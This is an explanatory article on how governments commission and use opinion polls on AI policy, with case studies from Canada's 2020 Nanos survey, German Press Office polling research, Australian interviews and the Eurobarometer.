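# Government-commissioned opinion polls in AI policymaking

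## What a government-commissioned opinion poll is and what it can be used for

A government-commissioned opinion poll is a survey that a government body orders and pays for. A private polling firm usually does the interviewing. The government body chooses the subject, shapes the questions and receives the results, and where no law requires publication, it also decides how much to publish. Governments use such polls to plan vaccination campaigns, learn taxpayers' opinions of the tax office, test advertisements and, more recently, find out what people think of artificial intelligence. In Canada, 33 federal bodies ordered 110 public opinion research projects, mostly surveys, for 12.2 million Canadian dollars in the year to March 2026, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *25th Annual Report on Government of Canada Public Opinion Research Activities*. Three years earlier, the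 total was 164 projects and 20.3 million dollars.

Officials can use a poll to inform a decision or to legitimate one. A poll informs a decision when officials see the results before they choose and could change their choice in response. It legitimates a decision when officials cite the results to show public support for a position they have already taken. One poll can serve both purposes, and officials who want it for legitimacy have an incentive to say they are using it to inform their decision.

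### One poll, from proposal to citation

A Canadian survey of November 2020 shows the steps clearly, because the polling firm and its client both published detailed accounts of it. Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of researchers and business leaders that advises the federal government, set up a Public Awareness Working Group that year. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the group's mandate was to raise public awareness and "foster trust in AI". In July it proposed a national survey, a round of online workshops and a report with recommendations. Whoever proposes a poll decides whether to ask the public at all, and for what purpose. Here the Council had chosen the aim of building trust before anyone asked Canadians how far they thought AI deserved to be trusted.

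Approval passes through several offices. The Treasury Board Secretariat writes the rules for federal polling, the Privy Council Office (which serves the prime minister and cabinet) leads the planning, and the procurement department issues the contract. The sponsoring department defines the project and picks the firm. In October 2020 the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, hired Nanos Research for $24,374.10. Control of the budget also gives control over the sample, and the working group conceded that it could not afford telephone interviews or samples large enough to report separately on Indigenous peoples or people with disabilities.

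The group had drafted questions over the summer on AI literacy, hopes and fears. The firm then designed a 12-minute questionnaire from the department's "content priorities", which appears in full in Nanos Research's *Views of Canadians on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents rated what AI can do and how it would affect fifteen areas of life, from policing to farming, and ranked who should take the lead in developing it. The questionnaire had no question on whether the government should regulate AI or forbid any use of it, so respondents could raise the matter only in a few open questions and a comment box. Whoever drafts a poll decides which topics it covers, and the percentages don't show what was left out.

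Fieldwork, the period of interviewing, lasted two or three days (the firm reports both) and surveyed 1,222 adults from an online panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys. The commissioner can choose when the interviews take place, in which languages and by what method. The firm then weighted the sample by age, gender and region, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less so that the sample matched the population. The 362 respondents aged 55 or over counted as 463, and the 124 from the Atlantic provinces as 80. Because 33 per cent of adults under 35 called themselves familiar with AI, compared with 13 per cent of the oldest group, the age weights lowered the national figure for familiarity by about one percentage point. The firm did not weight by education, which matters if graduates see AI differently from other people.

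Whoever writes the report also chooses which findings to emphasise. Nanos Research wrote in its summary that Canadians were "nearly seven times more likely" to expect a very positive impact on the country than a very negative one. The ratio is correct, because on a scale of 0 to 10, 47.1 per cent gave a score of 7 or more and 6.7 per cent a score of 3 or less. But on the questionnaire only a 10 meant "very positive", and the remaining 46 per cent were neutral or unsure. The same summary includes the finding that more than two in three thought AI could harm society, at the end of a bullet point about human involvement. A senior officer of the firm certified the report as politically neutral, as federal rules require, but the certificate covers voting intentions, party preferences and ratings of parties and their leaders, not how a firm words or ranks findings about AI.

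The working group saw the results on 10 December 2020, but their release came at the end of the project. Federal law gives departments six months from the end of data collection to deposit a report with the national archive. The firm delivered its report on 23 May 2021, almost exactly six months after fieldwork and ten days after the last workshop. The only news release on the project's timeline, dated 9 March, announced the workshops. Under a legal limit of this kind, the commissioner can still choose when to release the results and how to present them.

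The commissioner also chooses which figures appear in policy papers. The working group used the survey to find workshop topics on which people did not already agree, then drew on it for eight recommendations, including a free online course in AI literacy and government-led information campaigns. The survey clearly informed the choice of workshop topics, since the group had the results before it wrote the workshop cases. It is harder to tell whether the survey informed the recommendations, because a body with a mandate to raise awareness would probably have recommended more awareness-raising whatever the results.

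### The vocabulary of survey error

Much of the commissioner's influence lies in wording and sampling, for which survey researchers have a small stock of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading item | Wording that pushes respondents towards one answer | "Should the government protect families from dangerous AI?" |
| Double-barrelled item | A statement about two things at once, so that one answer cannot be read as being about either | "Schools should teach about AI and use it in lessons." |
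| Acquiescence | The tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says | The same person agrees that AI will create jobs and that it will destroy them |
| Forced choice | A pick between two opposed statements, each with its cost | "Strict AI rules, even if products arrive later" or "light AI rules, even if more faults slip through" |
| Weighting | Counting respondents for more or less than one person, to match the population | Too few pensioners answer an AI survey, so each counts as 1.3 people |
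| Margin of error | The range around a result that chance in random sampling explains, usually 19 times out of 20 | 50 per cent support for an AI law, give or take 3 points |
| Response rate | The share of people invited who complete the survey | 1,200 replies to 10,000 invitations to an AI survey: 12 per cent |

Real questionnaires on AI have most of these problems. OpenMedia, a Canadian campaign group, opened a section of its survey by telling people that the government's AI bill had come about "without meaningful public input", a leading preamble to any question about how AI should be governed. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, is harder to see. In the Canadian survey of 2020, 87 per cent agreed at least somewhat that programming limits what computers can decide, and 26 per cent agreed that computers can think just like humans. These shares add up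 to about 113 per cent, so at least roughly one respondent in eight agreed with both statements, which are in some tension. Pollsters can check for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

A poll question that mentions no drawback also invites agreement. In August 2025 the pollster Leger found 85 per cent of Canadians in favour of governments regulating AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, according to iNFOnews' *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*. The Angus Reid Institute (2026), a non-profit polling organisation, did mention a drawback. It found that 68 per cent wanted government to regulate AI heavily "even if doing so slows development", while 16 per cent would leave regulation to the private sector, according to HCAMag's *Can governments 'heavily regulate' AI and tech companies?* The polls differ in date and in much of their wording,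 so the 17-point gap does not measure the effect of mentioning a drawback, but it is in the direction one would expect. *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, a Dutch study of the pandemic, criticises ordinary polls more generally for asking whether people support a measure without showing them the dilemma that the policymaker faces.

For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 2.8 percentage points for 1,222 people. Nanos Research reported no margin because the formula assumes respondents are selected at random, and its panel members had volunteered. Elemental Data Collection, in a tracking poll for the Canadian government under a $3.3 million contract, could state a margin of 1.39 points, which corresponds to a random sample of about 5,000. A margin of error doesn't account for bias from slanted questions or from people who like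 AI being more willing to answer a survey about it.

### A channel, a means of persuasion, or an artefact

On the most favourable view, a poll lets ministers hear from people who never write to them. Officials need polls because they are bad at guessing what the public wants. According to *Do health policy advisors know what the public wants?*, health policy advisers underestimated the public's desire for smoke-free air, an error that may leave tobacco laws weaker than people would accept. *Exploring public discourses about emerging technologies through statistical clustering* points to studies over time in which governments respond to changes in prominent polls on spending priorities. But those polls repeat familiar questions year after year, and a single survey on a new technology is a much weaker signal.

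A rival account is that governments use polls to persuade. In 2012 Ireland's health department commissioned research on public support for alcohol measures that a steering group had already recommended. In *Waiting for the wave*, a study of Irish alcohol policy, one expert recalled the thinking that, with public backing, the government could claim "well, the people want it." The survey found majority support for every measure except a ban on sports sponsorship. So the poll was meant to legitimate the measures, but it took place before the government had acted, and one result was unwelcome. Politicians can also use polls to choose persuasive language, a practice that the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro call "crafted talk" in their work on American politics. Critics of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey programme, say its questions are worded to elicit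 support.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a more radical objection in a 1972 lecture. *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (Bourdieu, 1973) attacked three assumptions that he thought every poll makes: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. In the files of French polling institutes, he found more than two hundred questions on education since the student revolt of May 1968, against fewer than twenty between 1960 and 1963. Pollsters had started asking when schools became a political problem for the people in power, and they asked about what troubled those people. They often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum should change. Respondents then had to answer questions they might never have considered. He thought the resulting percentages gave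 politicians a new source of authority, because they could now claim to have public opinion on their side, as they had once claimed to have God.

He paid special attention to people who do not answer. Women declined more often than men, and the gap widened as questions became more political. Similarly, in the Canadian AI survey, 34 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men were unsure whether people who develop AI do so ethically. Over the whole sample, 48 per cent agreed that they do, 23 per cent disagreed and 29 per cent were unsure. A press officer who leaves out the unsure respondents can announce that two-thirds of Canadians with a view think AI developers behave ethically, even though fewer than half of all respondents said so.

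Bourdieu did not want to abolish polls, and granted that they could serve social science with the right precautions. The best reply to his argument comes from his own observation that a minister of education acts on telephone calls and visits from influential people, not really on polls. Defenders of polling can agree and conclude that the minister needs more polls. The Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Can high quality public opinion polls make a useful contribution* (2022), a summary of three trial polls for Australian decision-makers, gives as a main reason for polling that it keeps commentators and interest groups from standing in for the public. The foundation also holds that governments and parties poll less than people suppose. Bourdieu's point about agendas still stands, because polls that ask only the government's own questions give the public a narrow way to express its views.

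### What Australian officials say they do with polls

Officials seldom describe how they use polls, so an Australian study that asked them is unusually valuable. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) and the Australian Public Service Commission engaged researchers at Monash University to find out how policymakers use opinion data. For *Bridging Public Opinion and Policy*, Mendoza Alcántara, Bragge and Smith (2024) reviewed published research on the pandemic and studied a survey that the prime minister's department ran from March 2021 to March 2022. They also interviewed five deputy secretaries, a former minister and two social researchers, and held a workshop with 13 public servants, political advisers and researchers. The study covered only representative survey data, not focus groups or party polling.

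The review started with 2,032 publications and found three that showed opinion data feeding into a pandemic decision. In the case study, the team that ran the government's survey could not see how anyone used the results. Federal officials found the survey of limited relevance because the states led the health response, but it did help federal and state heads of government understand one another's positions at National Cabinet meetings. ANZSOG's project page, *Trust, Transparency and the Use of Public Opinion Data in Policymaking*, nevertheless describes the survey as data "used to inform policymaking".

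Interviewees gave two explicit examples of surveys affecting an outcome. One survey identified a community with high vaccine hesitancy so that officials could target it, and surveys also shaped the government's public messages. Both examples concern how to carry out a policy rather than whether to adopt it. The interviewees described polling as one input among many and never the main one, and said governments rarely admit to using it for fear of looking driven by opinion. Some people whom the researchers approached for an interview referred them to their communications departments, which suggests that many officials see polling as communications work. The evidence comes from eight interviews and one workshop, mostly with insiders describing their own conduct, so it is not enough to establish how common any of this is.

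Mendoza Alcántara and colleagues conclude by advising public servants to poll early, before decisions are firm, and to avoid questions about approval. For instance, officials should ask how people see the risks of a virus, not whether they agree with compulsory vaccination. This protects officials from the charge that they are canvassing for the government, but it also means their surveys can't record disapproval.

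### Five tests

Some signs separate the two uses. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008), a study of how the European Commission used research on migration, distinguishes knowledge that improves an organisation's work, knowledge that raises its standing, and knowledge that supports its position in a dispute. The last is closest to the legitimating use of a poll. Boswell argues that organisations that want to improve their work follow the findings closely and do not care who notices, while those that want to win an argument publicise selectively. She expected this case to favour symbolic use, so it illustrates the signs but does not establish how often they hold. They fit the Australian interviews, in which officials who used opinion data kept quiet about it. Applied to polls and combined with the choices a commissioner controls, the signs suggest five questions.

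1. Did fieldwork precede the decision? A poll can inform only a choice that is still open, and a choice may close well before the minister announces it.
2. Could respondents choose the option the government disliked? In the Canadian survey of 2020 they could call AI harmful, but they could not ask for a law.
3. Did the government publish unwelcome results, and did they reach the headline? A finding on page 21 of an annex is public in a thin sense.
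4. Who fixed the release date? A minister's press office can wait for a useful day. Producers of official statistics work under a code that limits ministers' influence over content and timing.
5. Did policy move when opinion and policy disagreed?

The most telling evidence of whether a government polls to inform itself or to win support is how it responds when the public disagrees with it. If most people want rules for AI and the government passes them, it may have listened to the public, or it may have written the rules first and ordered the poll for the press release. The record would be about equally likely in either case, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The same is true of the Canadian survey, in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat interested in learning more about AI and the working group recommended a course. Only when the public wants something the government does not should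 the two kinds of government behave differently. One that polls to inform itself should change course some of the time or explain why it will not, whereas one that polls for support has reason to drop the finding, reword the question or quote a different number.

Disagreements of this sort do arise over AI. Leger found 85 per cent in favour of regulation, but Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he would put less emphasis on it. According to meadowlakeNOW, only three of the 26 questions in the government's consultation on AI dealt with safety and public trust. Unlike a poll, a consultation is open to anyone, but the choice of agenda works the same way in both. Outcomes still need careful interpretation, because governments sometimes have good reasons to overrule a majority, and policy often moves or stalls for reasons unrelated to polls. Canada's AI and Data Act never became law.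 *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) attributes this to missed opportunities that delayed it until it died, so the bill's failure is poor evidence of a response to public opinion in either direction.

A government that leaves an unwelcome option out of its poll also avoids having to explain why policy ignored it. If the record shows no disagreement between poll results and policy, it matters whether the poll's questions could have revealed any.

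## Germany and Canada: what disclosed government polls show about why governments ask

An outsider needs a complete list of the questions a government asks in its polls to see what it leaves out, and most governments never release one. Durovic and Schnatterer (2026), in *Why governments want to learn about citizens' preferences*, could name only two national governments, Germany's and Canada's, that have committed to publishing the surveys they commission. Earlier research dealt mainly with American presidents, whose libraries keep the old poll reports.

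### How a question reaches the Chancellor

German chancellors have used polls since the 1950s. Officially, the purpose is to inform decisions. A 1977 decree instructs the Federal Press Office, which handles the government's communications, to research public opinion as "a decision-making aid" for the government's political work.

Under Angela Merkel, Chancellor until 2021, the government spokesperson told the Press Office which topics the government wanted to ask about. The office settled the wording with the polling institutes, which competed for the work by tender. Interviewing typically began ten to fourteen days after the office awarded a contract. The institutes sent summaries and data files to the Press Office, which forwarded them to the spokesperson. Every Friday the spokesperson gave Merkel a digest, usually two pages long, that also covered polls other clients, mostly news media,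 had paid for. She could ask for more detail, and on important topics requests and answers went back and forth, so Durovic and Schnatterer regard the surviving Friday reports as "the tip of the iceberg". They concede that it is hard to measure how far she shaped individual questions.

Merkel's government commissioned about 150 surveys a year between 2009 and 2013, according to Hager and Hilbig's *Does Public Opinion Affect Political Speech?* (2020). It spent about two million euros a year on them, or roughly 13,000 euros a survey. Earlier chancellors had favourite pollsters. Helmut Kohl took advice from the Allensbach Institute, and Gerhard Schröder was close to Forsa. Merkel's government hired all the major firms to get a more objective picture. This is some evidence that it wanted to be informed, because a leader who only wanted flattering numbers would have little reason to hire so many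 firms.

One of the reports the chancellor received opens with the coalition partners' quarrel over their planned tax cuts. It then notes that two-thirds of the population thought in 2008 that taxes and levies could be lowered, but only half did by the time of the report. In the eastern states, the share expecting considerable room for cuts had dropped from 74 to 52 per cent. A chancellor could use such figures either to decide whether to keep the promise or to work out how to explain breaking it.

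### How the records became public

For decades the government kept this research to itself. In September 2012 Malte Spitz, a Green Party politician, asked the Press Office for two reports. The office refused, and he sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The office reluctantly let him see its research for 2009 to 2013, though he could only copy it by hand. He and two journalists from the magazine *Der Spiegel* obtained 125 reports totaling more than 10,000 pages.

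Since January 2016 the Press Office has put its surveys online through two social science data archives, after an embargo of a few months. FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information project, obtained and published the Friday reports for 2015 to 2020. The government must also answer written questions from members of parliament. The Bundestag's *Meinungsumfragen der Bundesregierung* (2024), one such reply to a member of the far-right AfD, covers polls that federal bodies commissioned between 2000 and 2023. Durovic and Schnatterer used earlier replies to check that their own collection was complete.

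The embargo lets the government control poll results for the first months. A minister can act on a result or ignore it without facing public questions about it until the issue has moved on.

### Old promises and the next election

Durovic and Schnatterer wanted to know why a government polls on one subject and not another, and they started from a distinction by the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. In promissory representation, politicians make promises during a campaign and voters later judge whether they kept them. In anticipatory representation, politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next election, so they must guess what those voters will want by then.

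No government can carry out everything it announced, so a government that wants to keep its promises may poll on its own programme to decide which pledges to pursue. A government focused on the next election may instead poll on whatever worries the public, since preferences change and new ones appear. Durovic and Schnatterer expected the first kind of polling soon after an election, when the mandate is fresh, and the second kind as the next vote approached.

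Neither kind corresponds neatly to informing or legitimating use. Durovic and Schnatterer themselves point out that a government polling on its own programme may want better arguments, or figures to answer awkward media polls.

### Eight years of questions

Durovic and Schnatterer gathered every question the Press Office commissioned between October 2013 and October 2021, when the same parties governed together for two terms. They excluded questions about respondents' backgrounds, non-political items, some regularly repeated items and questions about which issues people found important. At least two coders assigned each remaining question to a topic, and a third person reviewed their decisions. Durovic and Schnatterer then merged the topics into 11 issue areas. Each observation is one issue area in one month, giving 11 × 96 = 1,056 observations. Some months had no questions and one had nearly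 500.

Four measures were meant to explain the counts:

- Ownership: whether voters in the post-election survey trusted Merkel's party, the CDU/CSU, most on the issue.
- Government priorities: the share of Merkel's main policy speech at the start of each term that she gave to the issue.
- Salience: the share of answers naming the issue when a weekly government survey asked what had concerned people most personally in the last few days, measured a month earlier to allow for the time it takes to order a poll.
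- The electoral cycle: the first three months of a term, the last three, and the routine period between them.

They also controlled for the government's popularity, economic growth, asylum applications, Covid-19 hospital admissions, European elections, the passage of time and coverage on the main evening television news.

The model is a Poisson regression, which suits counts. In simplified form it reads

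log E(*N*) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

where *N* is the number of questions on an issue in a month, the *x* terms are the measures above, and α is a separate constant for each issue area. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the expected number of questions changes when that measure rises by one unit. Because each issue has its own constant, the model ignores the fact that Germany always polls more on, say, the economy than on culture, and looks only at change within each issue over time.

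| Expectation | Main result | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions on issues the Chancellor's party owns | Rate about halves | Not significant in an alternative count model |
| More questions on government priorities | Rate rises 6.4-fold per unit, once salience is in the model | Not significant in the alternative model, without health and immigration, or with the salience of issues to CDU/CSU supporters only |
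| More questions on salient issues | Rate rises 14.8-fold per unit | Nothing reported |
| Most questions on issues that are both priorities and salient | The reverse: salience matters less when an issue is a top priority | Nothing reported |
| More questions overall just after and just before elections | No significant difference | – |
| Priorities count for more just after an election | Confirmed for the first three months | Not significant with a two-month window or in the alternative model |
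| Salience counts for more just before an election | Confirmed for the last three months; the first three do not differ from routine times | Not significant in the alternative model |

The multipliers look large because of the unit. A factor of 14.8 makes sense only if one unit is the full range from nobody naming an issue to everybody naming it. On that reading, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people naming an issue goes with about 31 per cent more questions the next month, and a rise of ten points in the share of Merkel's speech devoted to it goes with about 20 per cent more.

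The effect of salience is the most reliable finding, since it held up in every check. Media coverage had a strong effect on its own but none once the model included people's own concerns. So the Press Office seems to have followed what worried people more than what led the news, although the two overlap.

The evidence on ownership is weaker than the table suggests. The CDU/CSU owned eight of the 11 issue areas in the first term and seven in the second, and the only difference between the two lists is family policy. A model that uses only change within issues therefore estimates the effect of ownership from that one area, and something else about family policy could have raised the count after 2017. The evidence on government priorities is also limited, because there is only one speech per term and each issue's score therefore changes only once in eight years.

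The electoral pattern, the result that attracts most attention, is plausible but fragile. It disappears in the alternative count model, and the part about priorities also fails when the window shrinks from three months to two. Durovic and Schnatterer suggest, perhaps rightly, that two months may be too short because the winning party is still looking for coalition partners. But their claim to general readers that governments use polls in a "highly strategic" way is too strong for evidence from one chancellor and two electoral cycles.

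### What a count of questions leaves out

The number of poll questions on a topic doesn't show how people answered or whether the questions were loaded. If the government asked forty questions about pensions in a month, the count shows that it was interested in pensions, but not whether it was still making up its mind.

In the first three months of a term, coalition partners are bargaining over a joint programme, and Durovic and Schnatterer suggest that the Chancellor would want to test what should go into it. That would be the clearest case of polls informing policy, because the results would arrive while the text is still open. But a government that had already settled its programme and wanted to know how to sell it would ask about the same subjects in the same months, so a table of counts could not distinguish the two uses.

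The timing of polls during the pandemic gives a better indication of why governments ask. The government commissioned many questions at the start of each new wave of Covid-19, especially the first, although cases, hospital admissions and deaths were higher in the second. Ministers still have most of their decisions to make early in a wave, so the government may have been looking for information. It may also have been preparing the public for restrictions, and Durovic and Schnatterer leave open how it used the results.

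Schnatterer and Durovic's next study, *Government polling in times of crises* (2025), offers slightly more evidence about motive. It starts from the premise that polls cost money and each question takes the place of another. They sorted 11,502 questions from the same collection into 21 issues and modelled which issue each question was about. Issues controlled by Germany's 16 states had 44 per cent lower odds of selection than federal issues, and issues that involve spending had 36 per cent lower odds than issues of regulation. The government tended to ask about things it could change without spending much money.

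That pattern was weaker when the public was worried. The government asked more about spending issues, and about issues where federal and state powers overlap, when people cared a good deal about them, even though it had less room to act. Schnatterer and Durovic offer two explanations. The government may have wanted to respond to public concern, or it may have wanted "to frame or justify (in)action" by appearing attentive where a real policy change was unlikely. They call for interviews with the people who commissioned the polls, which is probably the only way to decide between the two.

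The German records also cast doubt on many older studies. Political scientists usually measure responsiveness by comparing policy with the available polls. If governments poll mainly on salient issues, and also follow opinion more closely on those issues, the available polls overrepresent the cases in which policy follows opinion.

### Do polls change what ministers say?

Hager and Hilbig looked for signs that the 125 reports Spitz had extracted influenced what the government said. Each report went to the whole cabinet and opened with a two-page summary addressed to Merkel and signed by Steffen Seibert, her spokesperson and the head of the Press Office. The summaries are dated, so Hager and Hilbig could compare what ministers said just before and just after a report arrived.

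They collected more than 20,000 speeches, articles and press releases by members of the government and paired them with the reports. To compare two texts, they turned each into a list of word frequencies, *a* and *b*, and calculated the cosine similarity, (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Then they estimated

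*Y* = α + τ*E* + β₁*X* + β₂*XE* + ε

where *Y* is the similarity, *X* is the number of days between report and speech, and *E* is 1 if the speech came after the report and 0 if it came before. The two slopes allow for any gradual trend on either side, so τ measures the sudden jump on the day the report went out. The method, a regression discontinuity design, works only if the exact day is as good as random.

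Hager and Hilbig compared speeches on the same broad topic as a report from the 22 days on either side of it. Similarity to the report jumped by 0.014, with a standard error of 0.007, from an average of about 0.126, a rise of roughly a tenth. In parliamentary speeches the jump was 0.047. When they gave the reports random dates 1,000 times, only 1.4 per cent of the runs produced an effect as large as the one they had found. The effect faded as they widened the window, which suggests that a report's influence was brief.

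Hager and Hilbig also asked whether ministers moved towards majority opinion. Research assistants who did not know whether a speech came before or after the report scored pairs of texts from −3 (strong disagreement with the public's view) to 3 (strong agreement). Agreement rose by 0.2 points after the report. Hager and Hilbig interpret this as a change in substantive position. They found it mostly on low-salience topics, where a politician can shift without being accused of a U-turn.

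The evidence about positions is weak, because it comes from 214 pairs whose scores had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.36. If the coders used whole numbers, about 86 per cent of pairs scored zero, meaning the speech had no bearing on the opinion in the report, and the result depends on about thirty pairs. Hager and Hilbig's own example is also modest, since it involves an expression of sympathy that did not itself change anyone's bill. Six days after one report found Germans particularly worried about rising energy prices, a government press release said that Merkel sympathised with people's concerns about electricity prices.

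The evidence on wording is better, but it depends on how the Press Office chose its topics and dates. Hager and Hilbig describe the office as an independent bureaucracy, while Durovic and Schnatterer say the topics came from the government's own spokesperson. If he ordered a poll on energy because the government was about to talk about energy, ministers' language would have moved closer to the report's whether or not they read it. Hager and Hilbig reasonably reply that reports did not cluster before state elections or parliamentary sittings, and that a gradual shift in language would not produce a jump on one day.

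They also checked opposition politicians, who never saw the reports, and found no significant jump in their speeches. But with all controls included, the estimates were 0.036 for the government and 0.019 for the opposition, and the difference between them is smaller than its standard error. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that both sides were reacting to the same events.

If the whole effect is real, ministers who had read polls talked more like the public, in speeches whose subjects their offices had fixed months before. They received the results in time and used them. But the change was in their speech, which fits Jacobs and Shapiro's "crafted talk" at least as well as it fits a government changing its mind.

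### German polls on artificial intelligence

Few people would name AI as the thing that had most concerned them in the past few days, so the German pattern suggests there would be few government questions about it until something drew public attention to it. ChatGPT did so at the end of 2022. About seven months later, between 26 and 28 June 2023, Forsa telephoned 1,506 German speakers aged 14 and over for the Federal Press Office's *Current Questions on AI (June 2023)* (2024). The poll asked how interested and informed they were, whether they had recently read or talked about AI, whether they saw it as an opportunity or a risk, and whether they wanted legal requirements for it. It also asked about the European Union's initiatives at the time.

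This questionnaire was more useful for policy than Canada's from 2020 because respondents could ask for a law. It was also well timed, since the European Parliament had voted on 14 June for its version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and the member states, including Germany, still had to negotiate the final text. In November, Germany joined France and Italy in proposing that developers of large general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal on the law in early December.

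The government had the public's views on AI law throughout the negotiations, but voters, journalists and opposition politicians could not examine them until the data went into the public archive on 3 January 2024, about a month after the deal. Any clash between the poll and the November proposal could therefore have embarrassed the government only after the deal. The delay was routine, since the Press Office embargoes all its polls for some months, but it had the same effect on the debate as a deliberate one.

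Other parts of the government sponsor a different kind of poll. The research ministry runs a yearly publicity campaign called the Science Year, whose theme in 2019 was AI. Wissenschaftsjahr 2019's *Deutsche zählen auf Künstliche Intelligenz als Hilfe beim Umweltschutz* (2019) is a press release dated 5 June, World Environment Day, whose headline means that Germans are counting on AI to help protect the environment. The polling firm Civey had found that about two-thirds would welcome an AI that helped them save resources. Respondents had little apparent reason to object, since the wording mentions no price, loss of privacy or electricity use by the AI itself. The headline also goes further than the finding, because people can welcome help without counting on it.

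In October Civey polled 2,500 people over two days for the same campaign, and Wissenschaftsjahr 2019 released the results with details of an evening event where the research minister, Anja Karliczek, would discuss AI in farming. The federal cabinet had adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, so neither poll could have informed it. The release dates, the headline and the minister's event all suggest legitimating use, or at least publicity.

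*Umfrage Chancen und Risiken beim Einsatz von KI* (Kettner and Thorun, 2024) presents a YouGov poll of 1,022 people on the opportunities and risks of AI, conducted for Germany's consumer protection ministry. Interviewing ended on 17 October 2024, and the factsheet came out on 14 November, the day of a conference in Berlin on companies' digital responsibility. The findings were thus public within a month, but the timing suited the conference.

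The signs Boswell identified in studying migration research fit these cases fairly well. The Press Office asked about legal rules and put the data in an archive where few people look. The Science Year asked about something pleasant and sent out a press release. The Science Year polls were done under Merkel and the Press Office poll under her successor, Olaf Scholz, so the change of government may explain part of the contrast. But the sponsors also had different jobs. The Press Office, at least on paper, researches opinion to help the government decide, while the Science Year exists for publicity. To tell whether a German government poll was meant to inform or to legitimate, one therefore needs to know which office ordered it and under which government.

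### Canada and the duty to publish

Canada's six-month limit is about as long as Germany's embargo, which kept the June 2023 AI poll private for six months and a few days. But Canada's rule covers every department that orders a survey, rather than a single press office. A Canadian counterpart of the Science Year could still issue an upbeat press release, but anyone could later read the full report and see what else the pollster had asked.

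The 2020 survey for the innovation department shows that even full disclosure may reveal little about a poll's influence. The working group had the results four months before the federal budget of 19 April 2021 renewed the national AI strategy with up to 443.8 million dollars over ten years, and the public got them only afterwards. The poll could therefore have informed the budget, but the working group's job was public awareness, and the questionnaire had no question about how much to spend. It had none about regulation either, so the survey provided no figure for or against the AI and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022.

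That omission raises an old suspicion that governments required to publish their polls will stop asking questions whose answers they fear. Saskatchewan, which had such a rule, regularly released its quantitative polls between 1991 and 2004, when hardly any other province did. For *Valuing Public Opinion*, Rounce (2010) asked people who had worked on higher education policy there in those years about this suspicion, surveying and interviewing former ministers, their assistants, officials, journalists, pollsters, university presidents and student leaders.

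Of the 13 people who answered the written question, 11 said that publication made the polls more valuable. Interviewees were more evenly split on whether polls would have more impact if the government kept them private, with 17 saying they would and 21 saying they would not. The most common reason given for expecting private polls to have more impact, at 41 per cent of responses, was that the government would have less public reaction to manage. The next, at about a third, was that it could ask better questions.

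Only six people gave that reason, and they were recalling events from up to 17 years before. But all of them had worked in or close to the commissioning of polls. They were two elected politicians, two senior civil servants, a ministerial assistant and a pollster. Their positions matter more than their number, because they were describing something that only insiders could have seen. No journalist, university president or student leader mentioned it.

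Some described ways around the rule, such as using focus groups, which were exempt, or having a political party pay for its own poll. Even so, most of the people Rounce asked thought polling remained important, and one official said the rule had made the government think more carefully about the research it did. A complete archive of Canadian federal surveys on AI could therefore still be missing the frankest questions, if a minister's party had asked them instead.

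An embargo slightly reduces a minister's incentive to avoid a question, because a bad result would stay private for six months instead of being published the next week. But it also prevents the public from using the result while the decision is open, as happened with the German AI poll.

Rounce had only people's recollections to go on, whereas the German records would allow a direct test of whether publication changes what a government asks. Durovic and Schnatterer's collection covers 27 months before the Press Office began publishing online in January 2016 and 69 months after. Their model includes the passage of time, and they report no lasting effect on the number of questions. But a government that feared publication would drop the awkward questions and keep the harmless ones, and the total need not change. A test would have to compare the wording of questions before and after January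 2016, and account for Spitz having already shown the Press Office that its files could become public.

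## The Eurobarometer: who chooses the questions, and the charge of bias

The European Commission, the executive body that drafts the European Union's laws, has polled people across the Union since 1974 through its Eurobarometer surveys, now one of the largest polling archives in the world. GESIS, a German social science institute, makes the data available to anyone, so outsiders can check what the Commission asked and what it did not. Critics who did so have accused it of choosing topics and wording that make Europeans look keener on the EU than they are. The accusation is relevant to AI policy because the Commission used the same system for its surveys on AI at work in 2024 and on digital policy in 2026.

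The programme has three main series. The Standard Eurobarometer repeats general questions, such as whether people trust the EU, at least twice a year. A Special Eurobarometer covers one policy topic in depth. Flash Eurobarometers are short, usually done by telephone and often limited to a single group, such as company directors.

### From a department's request to a published report

The Commission's departments, or Directorates-General (DGs), order most Special Eurobarometers, but each survey needs a place in the programme, which DG Communication runs. *Producing salience or keeping silence* (Haverland, de Ruiter and Van de Walle, 2015) cites an official of the Eurobarometer unit who said there was room for about 40 Special Eurobarometers a year and that no DG could have more than three. Senior figures, including the heads of the Commissioners' private offices (cabinets) and high-ranking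 communications advisers, then settled the final list. They chose topics that fitted the Commission's priorities, which at the time included jobs and growth. The official described these limits in December 2014, just after Jean-Claude Juncker became Commission President, so they may have changed since.

If a topic has to fit the Commission's priorities to be chosen for a poll, the Commission has probably decided to act on it before asking the public. The answers can still shape the details of a proposal, but they come too late to influence whether the Commission makes one.

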